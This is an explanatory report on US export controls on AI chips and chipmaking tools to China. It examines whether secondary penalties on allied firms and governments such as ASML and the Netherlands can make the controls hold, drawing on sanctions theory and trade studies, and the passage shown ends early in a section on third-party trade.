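# Can secondary penalties make multilateral chip export controls hold?

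## Chip controls, backfilling and secondary penalties explained

Export controls are laws that require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has used them for decades on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has also applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and has greatly widened its controls on the machines that make those chips. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, argued in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that advanced chips would help China's armed forces design weapons and process intelligence.

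Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies sell some of the same controlled goods as American companies, along with others that have no American equivalent, and they answer first to their own governments. These companies and governments are third parties in a dispute between Washington and Beijing. A secondary penalty is any punishment the United States threatens to impose on a third party for dealing with the restricted country.

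### What the controls cover and who sells it

| Controlled item | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Train and run AI models | Nvidia and AMD (US) design them; TSMC (Taiwan) manufactures most of them |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the AI chip | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Print the finest chip patterns | ASML (Netherlands) only |
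| DUV immersion lithography machines | Print most other layers of an advanced chip | ASML, Nikon (Japan) |
| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Carve, coat and check the silicon wafer | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Servicing | Keeps installed machines running | Usually the company that built the machine |

The Commerce Department sets the limit for AI chips partly by total processing performance and partly by performance density, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The limit changes with policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).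 The conditions are caps on volume, testing in the United States and a 25 percent tariff on the shipments, according to the trade news site PYMNTS.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips. It matters because the speed at which data moves between memory and processor typically determines how large an AI model can be and how fast it responds, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The Commerce Department added this memory to the controls in December 2024, in a rule that also applied to South Korean companies' operations in China.

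The machines are the hardest part to replace. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, puts them at 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, or fab. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, was urging Congress to tighten the controls, but his account of the market, in which five toolmakers, three of them American, hold 80 to 85 percent, is not in serious dispute. American companies make neither of the two most advanced kinds of machine for lithography, the step that prints a circuit on the wafer with light. ASML alone makes the most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has kept those out of China since 2019. China can still buy some of the second kind, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print through a thin film of water. A ban on sales by American companies would not, on its own, keep either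 kind out of China.

The problem is different in etching and deposition, where American toolmakers compete with Tokyo Electron and others. McGuire told Congress that, as of November 2025, the United States barred all American tools from advanced Chinese fabs, while allied governments barred only their more advanced tools. Allies also left servicing largely unrestricted, including the maintenance, spare parts and software a machine needs after its sale. American toolmakers had withdrawn their engineers from these fabs, but allied toolmakers still had staff there. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines working without ASML's help.

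A single government can cut off exports of a product that only one company makes, but when several countries supply close substitutes, whichever restricts exports first loses sales. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this a coordination problem because restrictions work only if all the suppliers act together. The sales at stake are large. ASML earned 27 percent of its 2025 revenue in China, according to CSIS.

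### Backfilling and diversion

Backfilling is when a third party legally and openly sells what a restricted supplier no longer can, so the seller can report the sales to shareholders. SMIC South, the most advanced fab of China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy anything from American toolmakers, but according to McGuire it has continued to receive machines and maintenance from companies in allied countries.

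Diversion is the covert shipment of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer, usually through another country but sometimes through another company in the buyer's own country. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department blacklisted a group of Chinese companies in September 2025 and accused some of them of passing controlled chipmaking tools to SMIC. These companies had been able to buy tools that SMIC could not.

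Diversion already breaks the law, so stopping it takes inspectors, customs data and prosecutors. Backfilling is legal, and governments can stop it only by changing the law or deterring the sale in some other way. Secondary penalties mainly target backfilling, although officials also use them against banks and traders that help with diversion.

### The penalties, step by step

| Tool | Who bears the cost | American link required | Who acts |
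|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule and de minimis threshold | The foreign maker or reseller of the goods | US technology, software, equipment or parts behind the product | Commerce Department |
| Entity Listing or denial of US exports | The company on the list | None in its conduct; the cost depends on its need for US goods | Commerce Department |
| Fines and prosecution | Companies and people who break US export law | Goods or persons under US law | Commerce (civil), Justice Department (criminal) |
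| Loss of dollar banking | Foreign banks and companies | None in the transaction; the cost depends on their need for dollars | Treasury Department |
| Secondary tariffs | A whole country's exporters, and their US customers | None in the transaction; the country must sell to the US | The president, under a statute |

American export law applies only to items under US jurisdiction. Items of US origin stay under that jurisdiction wherever they go. A foreign product that contains American parts falls under it if the product's share of controlled US content exceeds a limit called the de minimis threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the chapter of the regulations that defines their reach, sets this threshold at 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. For example, a German machine that costs $10 million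 and contains $2 million of controlled American parts has a US share of 20 percent, so by this test it falls under US law if it is shipped to Iran but not if it is shipped to China.

The threshold has exceptions. For listed advanced chipmaking tools bound for China, the allowance is zero if the tool contains even one controlled chip of American origin, unless the seller's country is exempt.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States applies its export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. It is a family of rules, each with two tests, and a product must meet both. The first is that the product comes directly from specified US technology or software, or from a plant whose major equipment does. The second concerns where the product is going or who will use it. The version for AI chips covers sales to anywhere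 in the world. The version for chipmaking tools covers Macau and a group of countries that includes China, and a further version covers named Chinese fabs. The seller must also know, or have reason to know, about the forbidden destination or user.

Since December 2024 the tool versions have also been able to cover a machine because of the chips inside it. For example, an etching machine from a country with no exemption may have no American parts but contain an ordinary control chip from a Taiwanese fab. That fab almost certainly used at least one American machine, so the chip counts as a product of American technology, and the etching machine can fall under US law too. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells sellers to treat any chip in a tool as a warning sign that the tool meets the test. McGuire concludes that a foreign toolmaker cannot realistically avoid the rule by redesigning its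 tools, because it would have to remove American technology from the entire chip supply chain.

However, the Commerce Department did not apply the new rules to the companies that matter most. It exempted exports from thirty-three allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, while continuing to ask their governments to tighten their own controls. McGuire wants the exemption suspended until they do, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give them a deadline.

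A claim of jurisdiction carries no penalty until it is enforced, ordinarily through fines and prosecution. The Congressional Research Service reports that Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million over sales to a Chinese military university. A foreign company with no American assets has less to fear from an American court. Enforcement abroad also depends on the host country, because US officials there undertake to act consistently with its laws as far as possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that obeying their own country's law does not excuse foreign companies from obeying American law. If a company's home country has a blocking law, which forbids it to comply with another state's extraterritorial restrictions, the company may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

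Losing access to American supplies can harm a company more than a fine. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may supply certain goods without a US licence. Adding a third party to the list for helping a listed Chinese fab is a secondary penalty, whereas listing the fab itself is part of the original restriction. The Commerce Department, which makes these listings, can also deny American exports to a company that has violated the rules. The threat is serious in chipmaking because, according to McGuire, the advanced tools of both ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on sophisticated components that only American companies make. However, a listing covers only the organisations it names, so an unlisted sister company may carry on buying. In September 2025 the department extended listings to companies that listed entities own by half or more, but in November it suspended the change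 until 9 November 2026.

### Penalties that need no American link

Under the foreign direct product rule, American officials claim that American law covers the machine itself. Secondary sanctions, which are secondary penalties under sanctions law, involve no such claim and can follow a deal in which no American person, product or dollar took part. The penalty is chiefly the loss of access to American banks, dollars or customers. DW's *Why does the US use secondary sanctions, and do they work?* (2025) quotes the business scholar John Forrer, who explains that, legally, the government is restricting its own companies and citizens from dealing with the offender. The foreign company remains free to trade with the restricted country, but it may lose the ability to trade with the United States.

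Secondary penalties usually target banks. To make payments in dollars, a foreign bank normally keeps a correspondent account, an account at an American bank. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), a law firm's briefing, describes how President Biden used this dependence in December 2023. His order allowed the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control to act against any foreign bank that handled a significant transaction for Russia's military industry. The office could restrict or close the bank's correspondent accounts, with ten days to wind up some business, or freeze its American assets and cut it off entirely. It did not have to show that the bank knew what the payment was for, and Akin Gump expected this to scare banks away from all Russian business. Dropping lawful business along with the forbidden kind is called over-compliance,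 or de-risking when banks do it.

Secondary tariffs fall on countries. In August 2025 Trump added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India bought Russian oil. He lifted it on 7 February 2026 under an agreement with India, according to *What You Need to Know Today Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Later that month the Supreme Court held that the law he had used, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, gives the president no power to impose tariffs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) read the court's reasoning as making the Indian tariff unlawful as well. Most modern American sanctions, including those on Iran and Russia, rest on the same law, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), but the ruling concerned tariffs and did not remove the threat of sanctions on banks.

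Congress has since given the president a narrower tariff power. An act that Trump signed on 18 September 2026 lets him charge tariffs of up to 100 percent on US imports from the five countries that import the most Russian oil or natural gas, according to Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026). Those countries could include China and India, according to CNA's *US Congress passes sweeping Russia sanctions Bill* (2026). Because the act targets buyers of Russian energy, a president who wanted to punish the Netherlands for ASML's sales would need another legal basis.

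### Three meanings of "hold"

Secondary penalties could make the controls hold in three senses. Companies may comply, as when a toolmaker turns down an order or recalls its engineers. Allied governments may align by adopting equivalent controls in their own law. Or the goods may stop arriving, which is the purpose of the policy.

Any one of these can happen without the others. ASML could obey an American order without any change in Dutch law, and might then stop complying once the threat ended. Governments could align on new machines but still allow servicing, so the machines already in China would keep making chips. Smugglers could still deliver controlled machines even if every company and government cooperated. Companies report their sales and governments publish their laws, but arrivals are hard to measure because smugglers don't declare controlled machines accurately to customs.

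### Why Iran and Russia serve as evidence

There is little direct evidence on chips, partly because Washington has exempted allies and so has not yet applied its broadest tool rules to the toolmakers it most wants to influence. The record on Iran and Russia is longer. For years Washington has threatened third parties that deal with them, using penalties on banks and, for buyers of Russian oil, tariffs. US export regulations also include foreign direct product rules specific to each country. Trade figures, bank decisions and court files from these cases show how third parties respond to such threats.

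The comparison has limits. Russia redirected much of its trade to countries that had not joined the sanctions, such as China, India and Turkey, often through small traders who are easy to replace, whereas the chip dispute involves allied governments and a few large, conspicuous companies. The United States also has a different kind of leverage in each case, because banks can hardly do international business without dollars, while its leverage over toolmakers comes mainly from their use of American parts and technology.

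## Theory: when a threat changes what a third party does

A company facing a secondary penalty chooses between two losses. If it drops the restricted customer, it loses that business for certain. If it keeps the customer, it may lose something larger, but only if the United States carries out the threat. The company does better to comply if

p × L > R + r

Here p is the managers' estimate of the chance that Washington carries out the penalty, and L is the business the company would then lose. R is the business it gives up by complying, and r is any further harm from complying, such as retaliation by the restricted country or a fine at home under a blocking law.

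Leaving r aside, a bank that earns 1 percent of its income from Russian customers and 50 percent from work that requires dollars does better to drop the Russian customers once it puts the chance of a penalty above 2 percent. It may well over-comply by dropping lawful Russian customers too, because sorting them from the unlawful ones can cost more than they bring in. A shell company that exists only to reship chips sells nothing to Americans, so L is close to zero and a threat of this kind will not change what it does. Toolmakers have a lot to lose whether or not they comply.

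### A toolmaker's break-even point

The following example is illustrative. Total sales are €32.7bn, which is ASML's figure for 2025, and the company earns the same profit margin on every sale, so sales can stand in for profits. Complying provokes retaliation that costs it another €2bn of sales. (A cash fine needs converting first: at a 25 percent margin, a fine of €500 million hurts as much as losing €2bn of sales.)

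Washington tells the company to give up China altogether and threatens every sale it makes elsewhere. If a fifth of its sales are in China, R is €6.5bn and L is €26.2bn. Including r, complying costs €8.5bn, so complying pays only if p is above about 0.33 (8.5 ÷ 26.2). The table repeats the calculation for larger Chinese shares and for a weaker penalty that affects only half of its sales elsewhere.

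| Share of sales in China | Sales given up (R) | Break-even p, all other sales at stake | Break-even p, half of other sales at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | €6.5bn | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 27 percent | €8.8bn | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 33 percent | €10.8bn | 0.58 | None: the penalty costs less than complying |

The 27 percent row shows ASML's position in 2025. For the threat to work, its managers would have to think the penalty nearly as likely as not. If only half of the company's other business were at risk, they would have to be almost certain of the penalty.

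These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the penalty cuts off American parts that every machine needs, the company has nothing to ship and loses its Chinese sales too. L is then the full €32.7bn, and the break-even p at a 27 percent share falls from 0.45 to 0.33. Washington could also demand less. If it asked the company to give up only a third of its Chinese business, and r stayed at €2bn, a p of 0.21 would be enough even with L at its original level. Managers who prefer a certain loss to risking the whole company would yield at even lower odds.

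China can counter the threat by paying more. If the company had a 25 percent margin and China offered 25 percent above the usual price, the profit on each Chinese sale would double, and the company would comply only if it believed p was above 0.82.

### What the company's own government can do

A government can shield its company, order it to stop selling, or replace the company's choice with its own bargain. A blocking law shields the company by changing r. If the law carries a fine worth another €4bn of sales, break-even at the 27 percent share rises from 0.45 to 0.62. A government can also threaten American companies in return, which lowers p by making Washington less likely to act.

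If the Dutch government refuses a licence for a machine, ASML cannot legally ship it, whatever p is, and the refusal stands even if Washington loses interest. A government's alignment therefore tends to last longer than one company's compliance, at least while that government itself wants the controls.

In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) study whether to press the company or the government, and their opening example is ASML. In their model, a dominant country, the hegemon, sells an input to a small economy and wants that economy to stop using equipment sold by the hegemon's rival. Suppose the economy's chemical companies cannot produce without the hegemon's input, while its telecoms companies use both the input and the rival's equipment. The telecoms companies earn 6 from the rival's equipment and 3 from the hegemon's input, and the chemical companies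 earn 4 from the hegemon's input. If the hegemon threatens to cut off only the telecoms companies, they will sacrifice at most the 3 they stand to lose, so half of the equipment stays. If it threatens to cut off the whole country, the government stands to lose 7, which is more than the 6 earned from the equipment, so it does better to ban the equipment entirely.

Companies are the better target when the rival's equipment works better the more companies use it. Each telecoms company that gives up the equipment makes it less attractive to the rest, but a small company ignores that effect. The hegemon can therefore push companies further than their own losses would suggest, whereas a government would take the effect into account and resist. Clayton and colleagues conclude that the hegemon should press companies when such spillovers are large or when the companies depend heavily on its input,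 and the government when the harm to the hegemon is large and other industries have much to lose.

Toolmaking fits the model poorly because ASML has no small Dutch lithography rivals for the hegemon to play off against one another. The spillover among toolmakers probably also runs the other way, since Applied Materials leaving a Chinese fab makes the business more valuable to Tokyo Electron. Clayton and colleagues note that if an activity becomes more attractive as others abandon it, the hegemon loses power with each success. Here, every toolmaker that complies raises R for those still selling. That is a reason to press all the suppliers together or go to their governments. But ASML's reliance on American components is a reason to press the company itself, so the model does not settle the choice.

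Threatening governments also lets Washington combine threats from unrelated fields, such as tariffs on farm goods and limits on chip parts. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. Both models rest on strong assumptions. In the one built around the ASML question, the government does nothing while the hegemon threatens its companies, so blocking laws cannot arise. When the hegemon threatens the government instead, that government can impose any restriction it likes at home. The hegemon also sells its input at a fixed world price, so cutting off a customer costs it nothing and everybody believes the threat, which in effect makes p equal to 1.

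### Why Washington might not punish

The real p, the probability that Washington would impose the penalty, is lower because the penalty would hurt Americans too. American chipmakers need ASML's tools, and so does TSMC, on which Nvidia and AMD rely. If the United States stopped American parts from reaching ASML, it would soon delay machines and spares for its own industry, which has nowhere else to buy extreme ultraviolet machines.

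The penalties that would frighten ASML most are therefore also the ones Washington is least likely to use, so p tends to fall as L rises. Suppose, again for illustration, that managers see a 20 percent chance of a total cut-off and an 80 percent chance of a milder penalty that reaches 30 percent of their non-Chinese sales. The expected loss is 20 percent of those sales from the cut-off and 24 percent from the milder penalty. Both are well below the 45 percent needed to make the company leave China, but the milder penalty slightly exceeds the 21 percent needed for the smaller demand. A modest threat attached to a modest demand may therefore achieve more than a drastic threat.

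Liu and Yang (2025) try to measure this kind of mutual dependence in *International Power*. They define one country's power over another as the difference between their shares of each other's imports, averaged across industries, with more weight on goods that are hard to replace. Taiwan is small but scores high over many countries because of its chips. Between 2001 and 2021, a rise of one standard deviation in one country's power over another was associated with 38.4 percent more diplomatic engagement between the two in the following year, or 18.8 percent when they evaluate the effect at the median. The result held in a test that used only the trade shifts predictable from import patterns before 2000, so the negotiations are unlikely to have driven the trade.

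The measure suggests that Washington should have plenty of leverage over the Netherlands overall but much less in lithography, where each country depends on the other. However, the events Liu and Yang count range from requests for meetings to military threats, and they say they cannot assess what the engagement achieved. Their finding supports the prediction that American pressure will bring Dutch and Japanese officials into talks, but it doesn't show whether they will then concede anything.

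By the time Washington discovers a forbidden sale, the machine is already in China, and punishing the seller will not bring it back. The only remaining reason to punish is to make the next threat believable. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, calls this a time inconsistency problem. Countries have good reason to announce that they will punish a partner that stops cooperating, but less reason to do it once the partner has stopped.

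A country can make itself more believable by ensuring that backing down would hurt it. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied how a leading country recruits others to its sanctions when they would rather leave the burden to the leader. The leader links cooperation on sanctions to another issue by making a threat or offering a payment. Reluctant allies believe the leader if it has accepted heavy costs itself or committed itself through an international institution, because it would then lose face by retreating. Across 99 cases since 1945, Martin found that costly measures went together with high levels of cooperation. Her sample includes only sanctions that some country imposed, so, as she acknowledges, it omits disputes in which nobody took the lead.

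By Martin's standard, the American position on chips is mixed. Washington has kept its own toolmakers out of China's advanced fabs, which costs them sales and should make Washington look serious. But an ally could reasonably infer from Trump's H200 deal with Nvidia that the policy is for sale. Domestic lobbying matters too. During the 1982 dispute with European allies over a Soviet gas pipeline, American companies pressed Congress to soften the measures, and Martin took this as a sign that Congress would not have backed a trade war. American chipmakers that rely on ASML would have a similar motive to lobby.

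### How coalitions come apart

An agreement with allied governments can fail even after all of them have joined. In early 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union. According to Drezner, the other main exporters met eight days later and promised not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina pulled out. Australia and then Canada increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

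Drezner's explanation is that each country's willingness to keep up sanctions depends on whether it expects the others to do so. One defection lowers everyone's expectations, and the sanctioned country knows this, so it waits. He tested the idea on 110 sanctions cases from before 1990. Where no international organisation backed the sanctions, more cooperation went with smaller concessions from the target, a result significant at the 1 percent level. For coalitions without such backing, Drezner concludes that "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one". Where an organisation did back the sanctions, more cooperation went with larger concessions.

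Drezner's argument is discouraging for chip controls, because no international organisation has called for them and they rest on separate understandings with each ally. He also doubts that a leader can hold such a coalition together by threatening its members, and argues that only inducements reduce a government's temptation to leave. International organisations help by passing payments to wavering members, reassuring each government that the others are standing firm, and giving politicians a justification for resisting lobbies at home.

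Two features of the chip case limit how well Drezner's results apply. He measures whether the target changes its policy, whereas the United States mainly wants to keep machines and chips out of China, and a coalition that lets some through may still partly achieve that. Advanced chipmaking tools also have far fewer suppliers than grain does. A Dutch defection on lithography would be easy to see, and only Nikon could follow by selling the same product. Drezner's remarks on Iran suggest that companies may respond to threats even if their governments object. He writes that a 1996 American law against foreign investors in Iran's energy industry helped to keep foreign capital away, despite European and Japanese protests.

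### Threats that work leave no penalty behind

Counting penalties misses the threats that succeeded. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argues that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede as soon as it is threatened. Most successes should therefore come before any sanctions are imposed, and the sanctions that are imposed are disproportionately the ones that were going to fail. Similarly, if ASML turns down a Chinese order because it fears losing American parts, the threat has worked but there is no penalty to record.

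An empty threat can leave as few penalties on record as a successful one. If Washington never meant to act, and ASML knew it and kept selling, no company would be punished. The two cases differ only in what the company did, so sales and service records are better evidence than enforcement statistics. Some penalties will appear even where threats generally work, because models in which each side is unsure of the other's intentions usually include cases where someone has to carry out a threat, as Martin notes.

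Alliances seem to make threats rarer and concessions larger. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, proposes that a government which expects many future disputes with its opponent will resist, because giving way now weakens it next time, while one that expects few is freer to concede. He also predicts that a country will threaten a friend only if the threat would hurt the country itself very little and the friend badly. His statistical tests strongly supported both predictions.

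The Netherlands and Japan are the kind of friends who might concede, but cutting off ASML would not be cheap for Washington, as the theory requires. The prediction also depends on the friendship. If Washington threatens the same allies over tariffs, defence and chips in quick succession, they have more reason to expect another demand and, by Drezner's logic, more reason to refuse.

### Third parties with aims of their own

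The inequality assumes that third parties act for profit, but some have other motives. In *Opening New Doors*, Wei separates countries that undermine sanctions for profit from those that do it for influence or security. Threatening the second group's trade achieves less because they may accept a financial loss to win a strategic partner. They also create a separate risk for the sanctioning country, which gives a rival an opening whenever it cuts its own ties. Wei suggests that American officials had this risk in mind in 2018, when they declined to punish Saudi Arabia for the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi while other arms suppliers, including Russia, were ready to step in.

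The sanctioning country has to weigh this before it starts. It must spend money to find violations and suffers further losses when it punishes them, so it enforces more strictly on the issues it cares about most. A formal model in Wei (2023), *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, implies that a country is less likely to impose sanctions if a third party would undermine them for geopolitical reasons or retaliate in other policy areas. In a companion model of how countries choose partners, they prefer those who share their views and add a lot of pressure, even when they can use secondary sanctions.

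Allied toolmakers sell to China for profit and report the sales, so they are the easier kind of third party to monitor and deter. ASML is also the partner that adds the most pressure, which in Wei's account makes recruiting the Dutch worth considerable diplomatic trouble. The weak point is that the Netherlands belongs to the European Union, which could retaliate on trade matters unrelated to chips. Wei makes no claim about whether sanctions succeed once imposed.

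Third parties can also be large enough for both sides to court. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model a sanctioning country, a target and a big bystander that may join either or neither. Both sides bid for the bystander, but neither can credibly make an offer that would leave it worse off than acting alone. They fit the model to Russian crude oil, treating India and China together as the bystander. The version in which the bystander cooperates with Russia best matches the actual trade and price discount. In that version, sanctions reduce Russia's welfare by 0.87 percent. An embargo by the sanctioning coalition could have reduced it by 1.45 percent if India and China had each acted in their own interest, and by 2.15 percent if they had helped the coalition.

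Because its promises must be credible, the coalition can achieve reductions of up to 0.5 percent, or between 1.25 and 1.45 percent, but nothing in between. For those middle targets, it is too tempted to act alone, so it can't credibly offer enough. Morgan and Xia study payments rather than penalties, and their bystanders buy the target's goods, whereas the Netherlands and Japan sell to China. The limit on promises still applies. If Washington offered to compensate ASML for leaving China, the company would have to believe that Washington would find the payments worthwhile year after year.

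### How using the threat weakens it

L is not fixed, because a company that fears American penalties can look for parts elsewhere, and its government can pay for the search. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this response for a dominant country's financial services. Payment systems become more useful as more people join them, so a single global system is efficient. It also gives its owner power, because the alternatives are small and are poor substitutes. Foreign governments subsidise the alternatives to protect themselves, despite the lost efficiency. In the simplest version of the model, each country ends up cutting itself off completely from the dominant system, and all of them, including the dominant country, are worse off than they would be with neither the coercion nor the defences against it.

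The dominant country can keep more power overall if it commits to limiting how it uses that power, for example through an international organisation, because other countries then have less reason to leave. This is an argument against frequent secondary penalties even if only American interests matter.

Power in this model also rises steeply near a monopoly. Clayton and colleagues point out that a hegemon controlling 95 percent of an input is much stronger than one controlling 85 percent, because the additional 10 percent outside its control gives a medium-sized country a workable alternative. For toolmakers, the first non-American supplier of a critical component would therefore reduce L more than any later one. Its parts need not be cheap or especially good, as long as toolmakers can keep shipping machines with them.

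They also estimate that American power rests largely on financial services and Chinese power almost entirely on manufacturing. This would make a threat to a bank's dollar access stronger than a threat to withhold machine parts, although estimates from broad industry data could easily miss a single indispensable component. China's manufacturing strength is a reason to take r seriously, because Beijing can withhold inputs of its own.

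### From compliance to arrivals

The probability p cannot be observed directly because it is a belief held by a small number of managers. The models either assume it or derive it from other quantities that are just as hard to observe, such as how much an American president minds losing face. The worked example can show that a threat with a 10 percent chance of being carried out is unlikely to move ASML out of China, but not whether ASML's board thinks the chance is 10 percent or 60 percent.

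A company's decision is also several steps removed from the supply of chips and machines in China. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) comes closest to modelling all of those steps. It applies a trade model of goods with both military and civilian uses to a possible conflict between the United States and China. In the model, American export policy is less effective than China's when the United States acts alone, but much more powerful than China's when the whole Western coalition coordinates. Reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because they depend on guesses about military stockpiles and how much Washington would pay to win.

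In their simpler two-country case, they suppose that for every dollar of American chips exported, 20 cents ends up with the Chinese military and 10 cents returns to American buyers inside electronics. The more the military share exceeds the returning share, the stronger the case for restricting the sale, but the case weakens if China can easily replace the American chips with its own. Likewise, if Chinese toolmakers learned to build good immersion lithography machines, the fabs would still get their equipment even if ASML complied in full and the Dutch government aligned its laws.

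## Cross-country statistics on third-party trade with sanctioned states

Political scientists and economists have used customs records to test whether third parties trade more or less with a country once the United States sanctions it. These records show what companies ship but not what managers believe about American threats. Most of these studies cover sanctions on whole countries, such as Cuba and Libya, and combine all goods. A few studies since 2021 look at dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and so are closer to chips and chipmaking tools. Two others look at what happens to trade after Washington punishes someone.

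### How the gravity model works

The standard tool is the gravity model, which starts from the observation that two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart:

trade ≈ k × (GDP of A × GDP of B) ÷ distance

Researchers estimate from the data how much each factor matters and add others, such as a shared language or a military alliance. They then compare the trade the model predicts for a pair of countries when one is under sanctions with the trade it predicts when neither is.

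Suppose the model predicts that an American ally will sell $100 million of goods a year to some country, and the ally sells $130 million after Washington imposes sanctions. The extra $30 million suggests backfilling only if the ally sold less before the sanctions. If it was already selling $130 million, perhaps because its companies had been there for decades, the sanctions didn't change its sales. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how well a study accounts for trade patterns that predate the sanctions.

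Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, gives every pair of countries its own baseline, so that the model compares each pair with itself in other years. He also corrects a mistake in older studies, many of which dropped every pair that traded nothing because they used the logarithm of trade, and zero has no logarithm. This excluded the cases in which sanctions had the greatest effect. Trade between the United States and Cuba, for example, was zero from 1963 to 1976.

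### Do allies undercut American sanctions?

Researchers use "sanctions busting" to mean a third party's extra trade with a sanctioned state. Much of it breaks no law, so it is usually closer to backfilling than to diversion. In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Bryan Early (2009), a political scientist at the University at Albany, examined 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and concluded that the sanctioning country's close allies were more likely than other states to engage in sanctions busting on the target's behalf.

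*Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States* (Early 2012) examined 96 episodes of US sanctions and found that allies cooperate when they have little trade with the target to lose. When they have a lot, they keep trading and rely on the alliance to protect them from American anger. The United States therefore gets help most easily from allies that trade little with the target, whose help matters least.

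Early's *Busted Sanctions* argues that traders look for the most profitable place from which to supply the target, and a government with many such traders has reason to shield them. If that government is also an American ally, Washington will hesitate to punish it. The United Arab Emirates had long been a trading hub for Iran, and its sanctions-busting trade accelerated after it formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. Across the 96 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2002, the profitability of the trade was the best predictor of which countries became large-scale sanctions busters. Early names Britain, Canada and Japan as typical sanctions busters.

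In his 2014 Cato Unbound essay *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, Early estimated that a single sanctions-busting trade partner makes US sanctions 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year and Washington 7 percent more likely to give up. Early, like Drezner in his tests, defines success as a change in the target's policy, but sanctions busting should do more damage in lithography, where one willing supplier could meet much of the demand.

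Early's numbers depend partly on which countries he counts as sanctions busters. In related work he used a 5 percent cut-off and a three-year running average. The course notes *Sanctions Enforcement* raise the fair objection that other cut-offs might produce a different list.

Golub has a more basic objection. Canada had been in a defence pact with the United States for at least ten years when Washington sanctioned Cuba in 1960. Canadian trade with Cuba after 1960 is therefore evidence about alliances only if the pact began to matter more once the sanctions started. Testing this requires a model that compares the effect of an alliance with and without sanctions.

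Golub's data cover 122 episodes of US sanctions against 71 countries between 1950 and 2006, and those countries' trade with 199 others. For the Cold War years, up to 1991, he found no sign that American allies traded more with targets than they normally would. For 1992 to 2006, he found that allies sold more to targets than usual but bought no more from them.

His figures for an ally that does 1 percent of its total trade with the target, in the later period, are as follows.

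| Trade with the target | Extra trade that goes with a US defence pact, no sanctions | Extra trade that goes with a US defence pact, under US sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Total trade | 24.1 percent | 41.5 percent |
| Ally's exports to the target | 16.6 percent | 49.1 percent |

Golub reads these percentages directly from the model's coefficients, an approximation that becomes less accurate for large effects. The exact conversion gives about 18 and 63 percent for exports. This means that after the United States imposed sanctions, an ally's exports to the target rose by about 38 percent relative to those of a similar country without a pact. The gap for exports widened as the ally's dependence on the target grew, as one would expect from Early's argument.

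The result held in most of Golub's alternative specifications. When he dropped the separate baselines for each pair of countries, a change he thinks makes the model worse, it held for exports but not for total trade. He also says he cannot rule out reverse causality, since countries that trade a lot may be more likely to form alliances.

Golub also tested whether American power deters sanctions busting, and found that it did not. After the Cold War, countries that were weak relative to the United States traded more than normal with countries it had sanctioned. This seems to count against secondary penalties, but his measure of power combines military and economic strength and does not capture how much a country's banks need dollars or its factories need American parts.

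Military ties may restrain some allies. Using data for 1990 to 2018, Willis and colleagues found that countries hosting more American troops for longer were less likely to bust US sanctions. According to their summary, *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?*, this held only where a formal defence pact existed. The effect faded once the troops had been there for forty years, a point Japan and South Korea passed long ago.

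### What happens to third-party trade on average

Early and Golub compare allies with other countries. Studies of third parties as a group usually find that they trade slightly less with a sanctioned state.

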